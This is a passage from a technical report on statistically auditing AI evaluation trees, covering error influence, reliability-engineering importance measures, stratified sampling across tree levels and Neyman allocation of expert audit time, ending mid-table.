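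Defining influence by whether flipping one node, with all the others left alone, changes the verdict would be simpler, but it can miss errors that act together. For example, if a root takes the majority of three leaves, and a misleading passage makes all three wrong in 1% of trees while all three are right in the rest, the top-level error rate is 1%. No single flip changes a verdict in any of these trees, because the other two leaves still agree, so the influence and the bound would both be zero. When the three wrong leaves are instead corrected one after another, only the second correction changes the verdict. One error in three therefore has an effect, and multiplying three leaves by a 1% error rate and by 1/3 gives the correct 1%.

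### Estimating influence without expert time

Experts have to measure how often nodes are wrong, but a computer can do most of the measuring of how much those errors matter. An engineer plants errors in past trees, reruns the roll-up, then removes the errors in the fixed order while counting how often the root changes. For a weighted average or an all-must-pass rule, each rerun is a short calculation. If an AI model combines the answers, it has to redo every step above the planted error, which takes computing time but no expert time. If 299 errors planted in separate trees never change the verdict, the zero-failure formula puts the influence of such errors below 1% with 95% confidence.

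The estimate is reliable only if the planted errors resemble real ones. Real errors may cluster in the hardest passages, or include more wrong approvals than wrong rejections, and random flips would reproduce neither pattern. Planting errors one at a time would also repeat the mistake in the majority example, so some trees need several related errors at once. Experts' past audits can supply realistic cases, because each wrong node they found comes with a corrected answer to feed into the roll-up. An AI model may change its verdict from one run to the next even without a planted error, so the engineer also needs to rerun some trees unaltered to measure this.

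In some trees, nodes also receive answers from other nodes at the same depth. The book summarizer of Wu and colleagues gave each node earlier summaries from its own depth as context, so an error in the summary of chapter 2 could affect the summary of chapter 3 before either reached the level above. A rerun of such a tree has to include the later nodes that used the faulty answer, and those nodes have to come first in the order of corrections.

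Reliability engineers use a similar measure called *Birnbaum importance*, the rate at which a system's probability of failure rises with the failure probability of one component. If the components are independent, it equals the probability that the others are in a state where this one decides the outcome. *STK3405*, a set of University of Oslo course notes, calculates a simplified version, *structural importance*, for a system that functions if at least two of its three components do. Component 1 decides the outcome in two of the four possible states of the other two, so its structural importance is 1/2.

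This 1/2 treats each component as equally likely to work or fail, which is far too pessimistic for a good evaluator. With independent error rates of 1%, a leaf in a majority of three is decisive only when exactly one of the other two is wrong, which happens 1.98% of the time. An influence of 1/2 would give a bound of 1.5%, about 50 times the true top-level error rate of 0.03%. An influence of 1.98% gives about 0.06%, which is still twice the true rate because when two leaves are wrong, each is decisive and the sum counts both. Correcting the errors in a fixed order avoids this double counting.

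Rausand notes in *System Reliability Theory* that Birnbaum's definition requires independent components. Miziuła and Navarro point out in *Birnbaum importance measure for reliability systems with dependent components* that definitions which are equivalent under independence differ without it. They can give very different values. In the majority example with a shared misleading passage, the chance that one leaf decides the outcome is 0, but a wrong verdict is 100 percentage points more likely in trees where that leaf is wrong than in trees where it is right. An auditor who borrows an importance measure from engineering software should check which definition it uses, because AI judgments based on the same model or the same text are unlikely to be independent.

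### Errors that no node made

The *Pride and Prejudice* mistake described earlier, in which a request for a dance became a request for "her hand in marriage", is a small decomposition error. Local audits could reasonably pass the leaf and any node above it that repeated the proposal, because each step is acceptable on its own even though the result is false.

An expert who read the whole chapter would have caught this one, since Wu and colleagues report that the wider context makes the dance clear. Other cases extend over a whole book. In a mystery, an early detail may matter only at the end. Small signs of love or resentment may each be too minor for a chapter summary, although together they are a main theme. Evaluation trees have the same weakness. Two individually sound chapters of a safety report could contradict each other, and if no node compares them, no local audit will find the contradiction.

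Starace and colleagues built the *PaperBench* rubrics on the premise that a parent requirement is fulfilled whenever all its children are, so that grading the leaves is enough. If that premise always holds, D is zero. The premise is more plausible for *PaperBench*, whose rubrics took weeks of work with each paper's original authors, than for a tree that a fixed algorithm cut from a text, but no number of leaf audits could confirm it.

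Only a whole-tree audit (a whole-subtree audit of the root) compares the final verdict with all the original material. If the verdict is wrong, the expert can look for a node-level mistake that explains it. If there is none, the tree has a decomposition error. Rerunning the roll-up cannot replace this comparison, because each rerun uses the same questions and the same divisions of the text.

The book experiment gives some evidence that the loss in quality between nodes and root can be large. Wu and colleagues had two labelers read each of 40 books published in 2020 and rate the models' summaries from 1 to 7. These ratings were significantly lower than those for any of the individual tasks in the tree. Wu and colleagues found this unsurprising because errors from every depth end up in the full summary. But labelers rated each individual task only against its direct input and the full summaries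 against the book, so the drop could come from accumulated node errors, decomposition errors or both. The experiment also doesn't provide a value for D, and it measured a loss of summary quality rather than how often a verdict flips. Still, averaging the ratings for the individual tasks would have overestimated the quality of the full summaries.

### Multiplying the accuracy of each step

A common shortcut is to audit each step separately and multiply the accuracies. *Governance by Evidence* (Veskoukis and Kalles, 2025) did this in measuring how often published studies of decision trees, a type of machine-learning model, use the kinds of input variables that privacy law regulates. From 19,405 records, AI models selected relevant papers, assigned each to an industry, extracted the variables, sorted them into data categories and matched them with laws. This produced 2,329 variable-law pairs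 that the AI labelled as regulated with high confidence.

A human reviewer who could not see the AI's labels checked a sample of 1,000 records. The reviewer confirmed 94.1% of the AI's outputs for relevance, 92.3% for industry, 76.0% for the variables, 80.0% for the data category and 78.6% for the legal status. The product of these five rates is 41.5%, and Veskoukis and Kalles used it to reduce the 2,329 pairs to about 967.

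Multiplying the rates is correct if each one is conditional on all the earlier steps being right. Veskoukis and Kalles state this condition but then insert separately measured rates. Some of these were measured only on items that the AI had passed at earlier steps, which the reviewer had not necessarily confirmed. If a paper has nothing to do with decision trees, any variable taken from it should also fail as a decision-tree variable, so the product counts one mistake twice. If the 76.0% already reflected all the irrelevant papers, relevance errors would not further lower the combined rate for the first three steps, and the 94.1% should not be in the product.

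Even if all five error rates applied exactly to the final pairs, the share with every step right could be anywhere from 21% to 76%, or about 489 to 1,770 pairs. The lower limit applies if no pair contains more than one error, so that the five rates add up to 79%. The upper limit applies if all the other errors fall on pairs whose variable was already wrong. Veskoukis and Kalles call their correction conservative, and it probably is if errors tend to fall on the same items, but the separate rates cannot establish that they do.

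The calculation also assumes that every error makes the final result wrong. If the AI assigns a paper on hospital data to the wrong industry, the match between a diagnosis code and a health privacy law may still be right. An industry error could have almost no effect on the total number of regulated pairs, but it would have a large effect on a breakdown by industry. Checking a random sample of the final pairs, each from the paper through to the law, would avoid both problems. By the normal approximation, 385 such checks would be enough to estimate the share of correct pairs to within 5 percentage points.

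### Node audits against whole-tree audits

The same choice between auditing steps and auditing results arises for an evaluation tree, and the bound lets us compare the hours each would take. Suppose first that every error is fatal and there are no decomposition errors. To keep the top-level error rate below 5%, the node error rate must be below 5%/224, or 0.022%. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 13,400 node audits with no errors found. At 4 minutes each, which may be too low for the upper levels, these audits would take about 895 hours. Experts could instead establish the 5% limit with the same confidence by auditing 59 whole trees and finding every top-level verdict right. At 13 hours each, this would take about 770 hours and require no assumptions about influence or decomposition.

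The two totals are close because an expert needs nearly 15 hours to check all 224 nodes of one tree, slightly longer than a whole-tree audit takes, and 13,400 node audits amount to about 60 complete trees. So when every error is fatal, sampling nodes from many trees saves no expert time.

Reliability engineers met this problem long ago with machines that they could test in parts. In their terms, a tree in which every error is fatal is a *series system*. *Transform-Resampled Double Bootstrap Percentile with Applications in System Reliability Assessment* (2025) gives the usual model, in which such a system works only if all its components do and the components operate independently. If every component passes all its tests, *Certified computation of Buehler confidence limits for system reliability* (2026) shows that the lower confidence limit on the system's reliability is

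α^(1/m),

where m is the number of tests on the least-tested component. With six clean tests of one component and eight of another, the 90% limit is 0.1^(1/6), or 68%, and the two extra tests of the second component add nothing.

The number of components does not appear in this formula because the first tests of all the components can be treated as one imaginary test of the whole system, the second tests as another, and so on. If every component has passed 59 tests, the whole system has passed 59 imaginary tests, which rules out a 5% failure rate. The book-sized tree therefore needs 59 audits for each of its 224 positions, or 13,216 in total, similar to the figure from the union bound.

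The formula also gives a reason to plan the component tests together. Easterling's *On the design of component test plans based on system reliability objectives* describes the common practice of dividing a system's reliability goal among its components and designing a separate test plan for each share, and argues for an integrated view instead. With two components and a 5% limit on system failures, separate plans would have to show that each component's failure rate is below 2.5%, which takes 119 clean tests per component. If the two are tested as one system, 59 per component are enough. Mazumdar's *An Optimum Procedure for Component Testing in the Demonstration of Series System* (1977) adds costs and looks for the cheapest component tests that limit both the chance of accepting a bad system and the chance of rejecting a good one. It assumes that failure rates are constant over time, so its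 plans do not apply directly to right-or-wrong verdicts.

For evaluation trees, node audits become attractive when most errors are harmless. Let N be the number of nodes, c the time for one node audit, C the time for one whole-tree audit and τ the limit on the top-level error rate. Assume for now that every node has the same influence I. The node error rate must then be below (τ − D)/(N × I). By the rule of three, this takes about 3 × N × I/(τ − D) clean audits, compared with 3/τ for whole trees. Multiplying by the times and rearranging shows that node audits take fewer hours if

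I < C/(N × c) × (1 − D/τ).

For the book-sized tree, C/(N × c) is 13 hours divided by 14.9 hours, or 0.87. Without decomposition errors, node audits are therefore quicker when fewer than 87% of errors change the verdict. The threshold falls to 44% if D is half the limit, and no number of node audits is enough if D reaches the limit.

| Influence | D | Clean node audits for a 5% top-level limit | Expert hours |
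| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0 | about 13,400 | 895 |
| 5% | 0 | 670 | 45 |
| 5% | 2% | 1,117 | 74 |
| 5% | 4% | 3,354 | 224 |

The lower rows take D as known, so their totals, though far below 770 hours, leave out the work of establishing it. Showing with whole-tree audits that D is below 2% takes 149 clean ones, or about 1,940 hours. Those audits would already give a top-level bound of 2%, so the node audits would be unnecessary. For a single evaluator with an unknown D, whole-tree audits therefore give a bound that assumes nothing about decomposition in fewer hours.

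Node audits can still save time when many evaluators share one decomposition. D depends mainly on how the tree divides the material and what each node has to answer, so a measurement made with one AI model should largely hold for the next if the documents stay similar. The measurement could be too low if the first model's mistakes sometimes canceled decomposition errors. Suppose a developer replaces the model ten times and keeps the tree. Measuring D once and running 1,117 node audits for each new model takes about 2,680 hours, while running 59 whole-tree audits for each would take about 7,670. Since the node bound and the bound on D can each fail 5% of the time, their sum holds with only 90% confidence for any one model. Restoring 95% confidence requires setting each bound at 97.5%, which adds about 23% to the work.

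Experts can also combine the two kinds of audit. *Maximum Likelihood Reliability Estimation from Subsystem and Full-System Tests* (Maranzano and Spall, 2024) does the same with tests of machines, including an aircraft-missile system, by finding the reliabilities that make the combined test results most probable. In a recursive evaluation, experts would use whole-tree audits to check whether the final verdicts are wrong more often than expected from the node audits and influences. A clear excess would point to decomposition errors or to influences that are too low.

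The weakest assumption behind these figures is that every node has equal influence on the final verdict. If an evaluator's root is always wrong and its other 223 nodes are always right, its node error rate is 0.45%, but every final verdict is wrong. A random sample of 299 nodes from many such trees would have a 26% chance of containing no errors, because it would include about 1.3 roots on average. Low influence at the leaves reduces the number of audits needed only if the experts also sample enough nodes near the top.

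## Sampling each level of the tree separately

A simple random sample of nodes contains very few from the top of the tree. A random sample of 59 nodes from the 224-node book tree contains on average about 53 leaves, 5 nodes at height 1, 0.8 at height 2 and 0.26 roots. About three-quarters of such samples leave out the root. The usual remedy is *stratified sampling*, in which the auditor divides the nodes into groups called *strata*, decides how many to audit in each, and draws a separate random sample from each group. The levels are the natural strata in an evaluation tree, although they are not always the best ones.

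### Strata and their weights

Let Nₕ be the number of nodes at height h, nₕ the number that experts audit there, pₕ the true error rate at that level and p̂ₕ the share of errors in its sample. The stratified estimate of an overall rate is

p̂ = Σ Wₕ p̂ₕ,

where Wₕ is the weight of the level. For the node error rate, the weight is the level's share of all nodes, Nₕ/N. The auditor can therefore oversample the roots without distorting the estimate, because the weights restore each level to its proper share. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, use this estimator for audits of AI answers and give its variance as

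Σ Wₕ² × (1 − nₕ/Nₕ) × Sₕ²/nₕ.

Here Sₕ² measures how much right-or-wrong results vary within a level, and is roughly pₕ(1 − pₕ). The middle factor, the *finite-population correction*, falls as experts audit more of a level and reaches zero when they have audited all of it. The factor is 1 for claims about future trees.

The weights are different for the top-level error rate. The bound derived earlier multiplies each level's number of nodes (Nₕ) by their error rate and their influence (Iₕ, the chance that an error there changes the final verdict), then adds up the results. The weight of a level is therefore Aₕ = Nₕ × Iₕ. With the illustrative influences assumed earlier, the weights are as follows.

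| Height | Nodes | Share of nodes | Assumed influence | Weight Aₕ | Share of total weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (leaves) | 200 | 89.3% | 1% | 2.0 | 40.8% |
| 1 | 20 | 8.9% | 5% | 1.0 | 20.4% |
| 2 | 3 | 1.3% | 30% | 0.9 | 18.4% |
| 3 (root) | 1 | 0.4% | 100% | 1.0 | 20.4% |

The weights add up to 4.9 rather than 1 because Σ Aₕpₕ is the average number of verdict-changing errors per tree.

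An auditor who samples the levels at different rates and then forgets the weights can get a badly wrong estimate. Suppose that roots are wrong 10% of the time and all other nodes 1% of the time. Equal samples from the four levels would contain 3.25% errors on average. This unweighted figure estimates neither the node error rate, which is only 1.04%, nor the bound on the top-level error rate, which is 13.9% before adding any decomposition errors.

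### Dividing a fixed number of audits

The next table compares three ways to divide 240 audits. It gives the *standard error* (the square root of the variance, which is the typical size of the estimate's error) for both targets, assuming many trees and a 1% error rate at every level. The true values are then 1% for the node error rate and 4.9% for Σ Aₕpₕ.

| Allocation | Leaves | Height 1 | Height 2 | Roots | Standard error, node error rate | Standard error, Σ Aₕpₕ |
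| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In proportion to node count | 214 | 22 | 3 | 1 | 0.64 points | 11.5 points |
| Equal | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 1.15 points | 3.4 points |
| In proportion to Aₕ | 98 | 49 | 44 | 49 | 0.91 points | 3.1 points |

Allocating audits in proportion to node count works best of the three for the node error rate but very poorly for the top-level verdict, because a fifth of that estimate then depends on a single root audit. Equal allocation is nearly as good as allocation by Aₕ for the top-level target, but only because the assumed weights are fairly even. If the influence of a leaf were 10% rather than 1%, the leaves would carry 87% of the weight and equal allocation would be a poor choice. Even the best allocation leaves a standard error of 3.1 points on a quantity of 4.9%, so 240 audits are far too few for a precise estimate.

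Choi and colleagues measured how much a poor match between sample sizes and weights increases error. They took GPT-5.5's answers to a multiple-choice test, of which 80.54% were correct, and grouped them by the model's stated confidence. They then simulated 5,000 audits of 200 answers each. The typical error was 4.56 percentage points with equal allocation and 2.46 with proportional allocation. The ideal allocation, which requires knowing the true accuracies in advance, reached 2.41. Equal allocation did worse because most answers fell into a few large groups, and it assigned too many audits to the small ones. The target was overall accuracy, so the weights were the group sizes. In an evaluation tree, the allocation should likewise follow the weights of the chosen target, which for the top-level verdict are not the node counts.

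Stratifying does little for someone who only wants the node error rate. Klaassen and Lenstra (2008), in *Why stratification may hurt, & how much*, give the gain over a simple random sample of the same size. When allocation is proportional and the auditor samples with replacement, stratifying reduces the variance by

(1/n) Σ (Nₕ/N)(pₕ − p)²,

where p is the overall rate. The gain depends entirely on how far the levels' error rates differ. If leaves are wrong 1% of the time and all higher nodes 10% of the time, the formula gives a reduction of only 4%, because most of the variation is still between right and wrong nodes at the same level.

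Klaassen and Lenstra also prove that stratifying makes the estimate worse when the error rates are all equal and the allocation is not proportional. In the equal row of the table, for example, 240 audits estimate the node error rate about as precisely as a simple random sample of 75. If the auditor samples without replacement, even a proportional allocation can lose slightly in precision, but the loss is negligible for trees of this size. It is 0.14% of the variance if the auditor pools ten book-sized trees with equal error rates.

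In the last phase of training OpenAI's book summariser, Wu and colleagues came close to equal allocation by picking each task's depth at random and then picking a random node at that depth. If the four depths are equally likely, a given root comes up 200 times as often as a given leaf of the same tree. They chose this rule for training rather than auditing, and they describe their node sampling as ad hoc. An auditor who borrowed it would need to add the weights afterwards, and would do better to fix the number of audits per level in advance, since random draws could leave one level with too few.

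### Levels with only a few nodes

A single tree has only one root and three nodes at height 2, so experts can audit all four instead of sampling. *Designing Ambiguity-Aware Clerical Review* (2026) follows the same practice in record linkage, the task of deciding which database entries refer to the same person or thing. Its reviewers check every item in the very small strata and a random sample from each large one.

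For one finished book-sized tree, experts could audit all 24 nodes above the leaves and 51 of the 200 leaves. If they find no errors, all 24 upper nodes are correct and, with 95% confidence, fewer than 10 leaves are wrong. A simple random sample would need 57 audits without an error to show, with the same confidence, that fewer than 10 of the 224 nodes are wrong, but some of those wrong nodes could be at the top. Auditing the levels separately takes 18 more audits and rules out errors above the leaves.

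However, auditing every upper node of one tree provides very little information about future trees. If experts audit one root and find no error, the 95% upper confidence bound on the root's error rate is still 95%. To lower that bound to 5%, they have to audit the roots of 59 trees and find no errors. The same holds for any other level with one node per tree, so the auditor has to pool each level's audits across many trees.

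When the trees differ in size, the pooled error rate can differ from the average of the trees' error rates. Suppose one tree has 100 leaves, all correct, and another has 300 leaves, 12 of them wrong. The average of the two error rates is 2%, but the pooled rate is 12/400, or 3%. The bound should use the pooled rate, because multiplying it by the average of 200 leaves per tree gives the true average of 6 wrong leaves per tree. The auditor should therefore sample from a single list of all the trees' leaves. Picking a tree at random and then a leaf within it would give too much weight to the leaves of short documents.

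Auditors can also merge small strata. Choi and colleagues merged neighbouring confidence groups until each contained at least 25 answers. Merging height 2 with the roots takes more care, because three-quarters of the merged nodes would be at height 2 although the roots have 53% of the combined weight (1.0 of 1.9). A simple random draw from the merged group would therefore select roots too rarely, which is the problem stratification was meant to fix. The auditor can avoid this by drawing a root with probability 53% and a node at height 2 otherwise.

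### Height, depth and type of node

Grouping nodes by height or by depth gives the same strata in an even tree but not in an uneven one. For example, a safety report might have several long chapters and a one-page appendix whose verdict goes straight to the root. The appendix node is a leaf, at height 0, but it is also at depth 1, alongside nodes that each combine dozens of verdicts. Grouping by height puts it with the other leaves, which involve the same kind of work and probably have similar error rates. Depth is a better guide to influence, since an error in the appendix passes through only one more step. A sensible compromise is to group by height but put leaves that feed directly into the root in their own stratum. Roots should also form a single stratum whatever their height. A short document may have its root at height 2 and a long one at height 3, but in both cases an error in the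 root's own step always changes the verdict.

Sometimes neither measure is the best basis for strata. *CPU Simulation Using Two-Phase Stratified Sampling* (2026) points out, for a very different application, that the variance of a stratified estimate depends only on the variation within strata, so each stratum should contain similar units. The type of judgment may separate good nodes from bad ones better than the level does. Suppose a tenth of the leaves require the AI to read a table, and it gets 15% of those wrong but only 0.5% of the rest. By the formula of Klaassen and Lenstra, stratifying the leaves by type would reduce the variance of their estimated error rate by about 10%, even with proportional allocation. The gain can be larger if the auditor also shifts audits toward the difficult type.

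A node's type can also matter because errors on some types have more influence than errors on others. The critical and ordinary leaves in *Mind2Web 2* are at the same height, but giving them the same weight would understate the effect of errors on critical leaves and overstate it for ordinary ones.

The estimate is valid even if the strata don't reflect the error rates accurately, because it relies only on random sampling within each stratum and on the known stratum sizes. Choi and colleagues found that models' stated confidence was often far from their actual accuracy but still worked as a basis for grouping. The auditor must, however, assign every node to a stratum without looking at the audit results. Someone who found three errors and then created a stratum around them could make the remaining strata look more accurate than they are. Using every combination of four levels and three types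 would create twelve strata, many of them small, so it is usually better to keep only the distinctions that substantially change the error rate or the influence.

### Separate guarantees for each level

If the auditor samples each level, they can make a separate claim about each. They need 59 audits, all finding no errors, to claim with 95% confidence that a single level's error rate is below 5%. If they make four such claims, each with a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong could approach 20%.

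As with the developer who tried ten versions of an evaluator, the auditor can divide the permitted 5% chance of error by the number of claims, here four. Each level then needs 86 audits, the smallest n for which 0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.0125, making 344 in total. *SemReuse* (2026), a method for deciding when a database system can reuse stored answers to natural-language queries, also splits the permitted error equally among the groups of records it assumes to be relevant. It pools the groups of records it has discarded and computes a single bound for them instead of one for each group.

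With 86 audits per level, the auditor can certify each level separately, so an error in the sample from height 1 doesn't prevent certifying the other three. If the auditor agrees in advance to make no claim unless all four samples are clean, 59 audits per level are enough, or 236 in total. If some level has an error rate of 5% or more, the auditor can make a false claim only when all 59 of that level's audits are clean, which happens at most 5% of the time.

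Separate guarantees help the auditor decide which level to repair, but they are an inefficient way to assess the top-level verdict, because four error rates just under 5% still allow Σ Aₕpₕ to be as high as 4.9 × 5%, or 24.5%. To reach a top-level limit of 5% this way, assuming no decomposition errors, the auditor must show that each level's rate is below 5%/4.9, or 1.02%. This takes 428 clean audits per level, or 1,712 in all.

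### One bound for the whole tree

If the auditor only needs a limit on the weighted total, the auditor can treat the four samples as a single piece of evidence. The derivation below is original to this report, but each step is standard. It assumes, as before, that the experts are right, errors in the sampled nodes are independent, and the influences are known.

The probability that every sample is clean is

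Π (1 − pₕ)ⁿʰ, multiplied over the levels, with nₕ as the exponent.

After clean results throughout, the auditor can rule out every combination of error rates for which this product is at most α. Since 1 − p is never greater than e⁻ᵖ, the combinations that remain all satisfy

Σ nₕpₕ < ln(1/α), which is about 3 for 95% confidence.

The left-hand side is the number of errors one would expect in the samples. Clean samples therefore leave room for about three expected errors, and in the worst case all of them belong to the level where each audit represents the most weight. This gives

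Σ Aₕpₕ < 3 × the largest value of Aₕ/nₕ.

For a given number of audits, the bound is lowest when Aₕ/nₕ is the same at every level, so the audits should be divided among the levels in proportion to the weights. The next table shows how much this matters for a top-level limit of 5%, again without decomposition errors. Its totals come from the exact product rather than the approximation.

| Plan | Leaves | Height 1 | Height 2 | Roots | Total clean audits |
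| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joint bound, in proportion to node count | 11,800 | 1,180 | 177 | 59 | 13,216 |
| Separate bounds, equal numbers | 428 | 428 | 428 | 428 | 1,712 |
| Joint bound, equal numbers | 119 | 119 | 119 | 119 | 476 |
| Joint bound, in proportion to Aₕ | 120 | 60 | 54 | 60 | 294 |

The first row requires as many audits as if every error were fatal. The low influence of the leaves doesn't reduce that number, because the auditor still needs 59 roots and draws 223 other nodes for each one. Auditing by weight cuts the total by a factor of 45, to 294 audits. These would take about 20 hours at 4 minutes each, but more than half are above the leaves, where a check may well take longer.

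Stratifying by weight is also at least as likely to catch a bad evaluator as one pooled sample of the same size. In the pooled version, the auditor picks a level at random for each audit, with probability Aₕ/A, where A is the sum of the weights, and then picks a node from that level. Each audit finds an error with probability q = Σ Aₕpₕ/A, so n audits are all clean with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. In the stratified version with nₕ = n × Aₕ/A, the probability that all the audits are clean is the n-th power of a weighted geometric mean of the values 1 − pₕ. A geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean with the same weights, which here is 1 − q, so the pooled bound also holds for the stratified plan. In this example the pooled sample needs 293 audits, and the stratified plan needs one more because of rounding. When the levels have different error rates, the stratified plan is more likely than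 the pooled one to catch a bad evaluator.

Like any zero-failure plan, this one rejects many good evaluators. An evaluator with an error rate of 0.2% at every level, which keeps Σ Aₕpₕ just below 1%, passes all 294 audits only 56% of the time.

### When the samples contain errors

If experts do find errors, the calculation is again simplest when audits are divided in proportion to the weights. Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1956 that, for a given average error rate, an unusually low total number of errors is less likely when the rates are unequal than when they are equal. The auditor can therefore add up the errors from all levels and use the ordinary binomial bound for one sample. One error in the 294 audits, at any level, raises the bound on Σ Aₕpₕ from 5.0% to 7.9%. A plan that allows one error and still guarantees a bound of 5% needs about 464 audits.

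For other allocations, adding up the errors is not safe, because each error found in a thinly sampled level represents more unseen errors. *Inference about binary populations from stratified samples*, a chapter with working code, compares methods that bound the total number of wrong items in a finite population and are valid for any allocation.

The oldest of them, Wright's method, computes a separate bound for each stratum at a stricter confidence level and adds the bounds together. Wendell and Schmee's 1996 method takes a given total number of errors and finds which way of distributing them among the strata makes a sample estimate as low as the observed one most likely. If that probability is below 5%, the method rules out the total. The chapter's own method multiplies the strata's separate probabilities and corrects for having combined them. It finds the distribution with the largest product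 by adding one error at a time to the stratum where it reduces the product least.

In one example, the strata contain 200 and 100 items, and samples of 50 and 25 contain no errors. The 95% upper bound on the total number of errors is 23 by Wright's method, 16 by the chapter's method and 10 by Wendell and Schmee's. A simple random sample of 75 from the 300 items with no errors would also give 10, as expected from the argument above, because the samples are proportional to the strata. Another example has two strata of 5,000 items each, with 2 errors in a sample of 100 and 1 in a sample of 50. Wendell and Schmee's bound is 599 errors, which comes from a distribution with 597 of them in the stratum with the smaller sample.

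The tightest method is not always practical. *Exact and Conservative Inference for the Average Treatment Effect in Stratified Experiments* (Li, Spertus and Stark, 2025) describes Wendell and Schmee's method as computationally intractable beyond about three strata, while the chapter's newer method still takes little computation with many. In a test with four strata of 100 items, Wendell and Schmee's method had not finished after a week, and the newer one took less than a second. The newer method can also give a smaller bound when error rates differ greatly between strata. With three strata of 100, samples of 25 from each, and 20, 0 and 0 errors, its bound is 102, compared with 105 for Wendell and Schmee's.

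A book-sized tree has four levels, just above the practical limit for Wendell and Schmee's method. For claims about a set of finished trees, the auditor can get below that limit by auditing every root and every node at height 2, which leaves only two levels to sample. These methods also count every error equally, so they suit the node error rate. For the top-level verdict, the search has to maximize the weighted total Σ Aₕpₕ instead of the number of errors, a change that the chapter does not cover.

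*One-sided coverage intervals for a proportion* (Kott and Liu, 2009) also gives faster approximations, which correct the usual normal one-sided interval for stratified samples. These corrections are worth considering when the samples contain a fair number of errors. The uncorrected interval is unsuitable when errors are rare. If an evaluator is wrong on 1% of nodes at each level, 240 audits will find no errors about 9% of the time. The estimated variance is then zero, so the uncorrected interval includes only an error rate of exactly zero.

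## Dividing the audits when levels differ in cost and variance

Allocating audits by the weights Aₕ matches each level's share to its effect on the final verdict, but it ignores differences in how long audits take and how much their results vary. Under the earlier assumption, an expert takes about 4 minutes to audit a leaf, but a node that combines a dozen answers may take much longer. Error rates also differ between levels, and audit results vary more at a level with more errors. Survey statisticians have a rule that accounts for both time and variance.

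Neyman (1934), in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, worked out how to divide a sample of a given size among strata to get the most precise estimate, a rule now called *Neyman allocation*. The British statistician Arthur Bowley had required every unit to have the same chance of selection. As *Sample survey theory and methods* recounts, Neyman relaxed this condition, so that a survey could reach a given precision with fewer units by sampling some strata more heavily. The Russian statistician Alexander Tchuprow had published the same allocation in 1923, and Fienberg and Tanur (1995) describe an acrimonious dispute over who first obtained the basic results of sampling theory. They still give Neyman's paper a pivotal role in turning the mathematics into practical plans for large surveys.

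### Deriving the rule

When the samples from different strata are independent, the variance of a weighted total is the sum of the separate variances, each multiplied by the square of its weight. William Cochran's textbook *Sampling Techniques* proves this for stratified samples in general. For an estimate of Σ Aₕpₕ over many trees, the variance is therefore

V = Σ Aₕ²Sₕ²/nₕ,

where Sₕ is the standard deviation of right-or-wrong results at height h, or √(pₕ(1 − pₕ)). It is 0.5 when half the nodes are wrong, 0.2 when 4% are wrong and 0.07 when 0.5% are.

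Let cₕ be the time one audit takes at height h, and T the total time available. An additional audit at height h lowers V by Aₕ²Sₕ²/(nₕ(nₕ + 1)), or roughly Aₕ²Sₕ²/nₕ². Dividing by cₕ gives the reduction per minute of expert time. If a minute reduces V more at one level than at another, the auditor can improve the plan by moving time to the first level, where each further audit then helps a little less. The improvements stop when Aₕ²Sₕ²/(cₕnₕ²) is the same at every level, which means that

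nₕ is proportional to AₕSₕ/√cₕ.

The budget fixes the actual numbers and the lowest variance it can buy:

nₕ = T × (AₕSₕ/√cₕ) / Σ AₖSₖ√cₖ, and V = (Σ AₖSₖ√cₖ)² / T,

with both sums running over all the levels.

SAS's *The SURVEYSELECT Procedure*, the manual for a program that draws survey samples, gives the same rule with the number of units in a stratum in place of Aₕ. These shares also minimise the expert time needed to reach a specified variance. Because of the square root, a level whose audits take four times as long gets half as many audits as it otherwise would, so it still uses more expert time.

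The rule also works for claims about a set of finished trees. *TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) gives the variance for sampling without replacement, and the finite-population correction subtracts the same amount however the auditor divides the sample. The rule needs adjusting only when it calls for more nodes than a level contains. The auditor then checks that whole level and divides the remaining time among the others by the same formula.

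The formula rarely gives whole numbers. Morikawa and colleagues show that, when all audits cost the same, an auditor can find the best whole-number plan by adding one audit at a time, always where it reduces the variance most. The calculation is the same as the Huntington–Hill method, which divides the seats of the US House of Representatives among the states. When costs differ, the auditor compares the reductions per minute. *Optimal dynamic sample allocation among strata* describes an ordering of this kind. Wherever sampling stops, no allocation that costs the same or less has a smaller variance. Experts who might run out of time could audit the nodes in such an order.

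### The book-sized tree as an example

Suppose the tree with 200, 20, 3 and 1 nodes has the following error rates and influences. The influences of the two lowest levels are twice those in the earlier examples.

| Height | Nodes | Error rate | Influence | Weight Aₕ | Standard deviation Sₕ | AₕSₕ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (leaves) | 200 | 0.5% | 2% | 4.0 | 0.071 | 0.282 |
| 1 | 20 | 1% | 10% | 2.0 | 0.099 | 0.199 |
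| 2 | 3 | 2% | 30% | 0.9 | 0.140 | 0.126 |
| 3 (root) | 1 | 4% | 100% | 1.0 | 0.196 | 0.196 |

The true value of Σ Aₕpₕ is then 9.8%, of which the roots account for 4 percentage points. The best division depends on how long the audits take, and these times are also assumed.

| Division of the audits | Leaves | Height 1 | Height 2 | Roots |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In proportion to node count | 89% | 9% | 1% | 0.4% |
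| Neyman, local audits of 4, 15, 15 and 15 minutes | 51% | 19% | 12% | 18% |
| Neyman, whole-subtree audits of 4, 35, 240 and 780 minutes | 74% | 18% | 4% | 4% |

With local audits, the roots get about 40 times as many audits as they would in proportion to their number. Leaves still make up half of the sample but take only 22% of the experts' time. With whole-subtree audits, each root audit takes 13 hours, so the roots' share falls to 4% of the audits, but those audits use 60% of the time. Out of a 40-hour budget, the roots would get about 24 hours, not quite enough for two audits.

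The last row keeps the same weights and error rates to show the effect of cost alone. In practice, a whole-subtree audit also counts errors that a node inherited from below, so the rates would be higher, and adding up the levels would count some mistakes several times. Whole-subtree audits of roots measure the top-level error rate directly, so someone who wants only that rate doesn't need whole-subtree audits at lower levels. Dividing these audits among the levels makes more sense when people also rely on the intermediate verdicts, for example to decide which chapters of a safety report need more work. The weights should then reflect how much each of those verdicts matters.

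The table below compares the alternative ways to divide 40 hours of local audits. The last column gives the time each division would need to match the precision of Neyman allocation.

| Division of the audits | Leaves | Height 1 | Height 2 | Roots | Standard error of Σ Aₕpₕ | Hours for equal precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In proportion to node count | 414 | 41 | 6 | 2 | 14.9 points | 321 |
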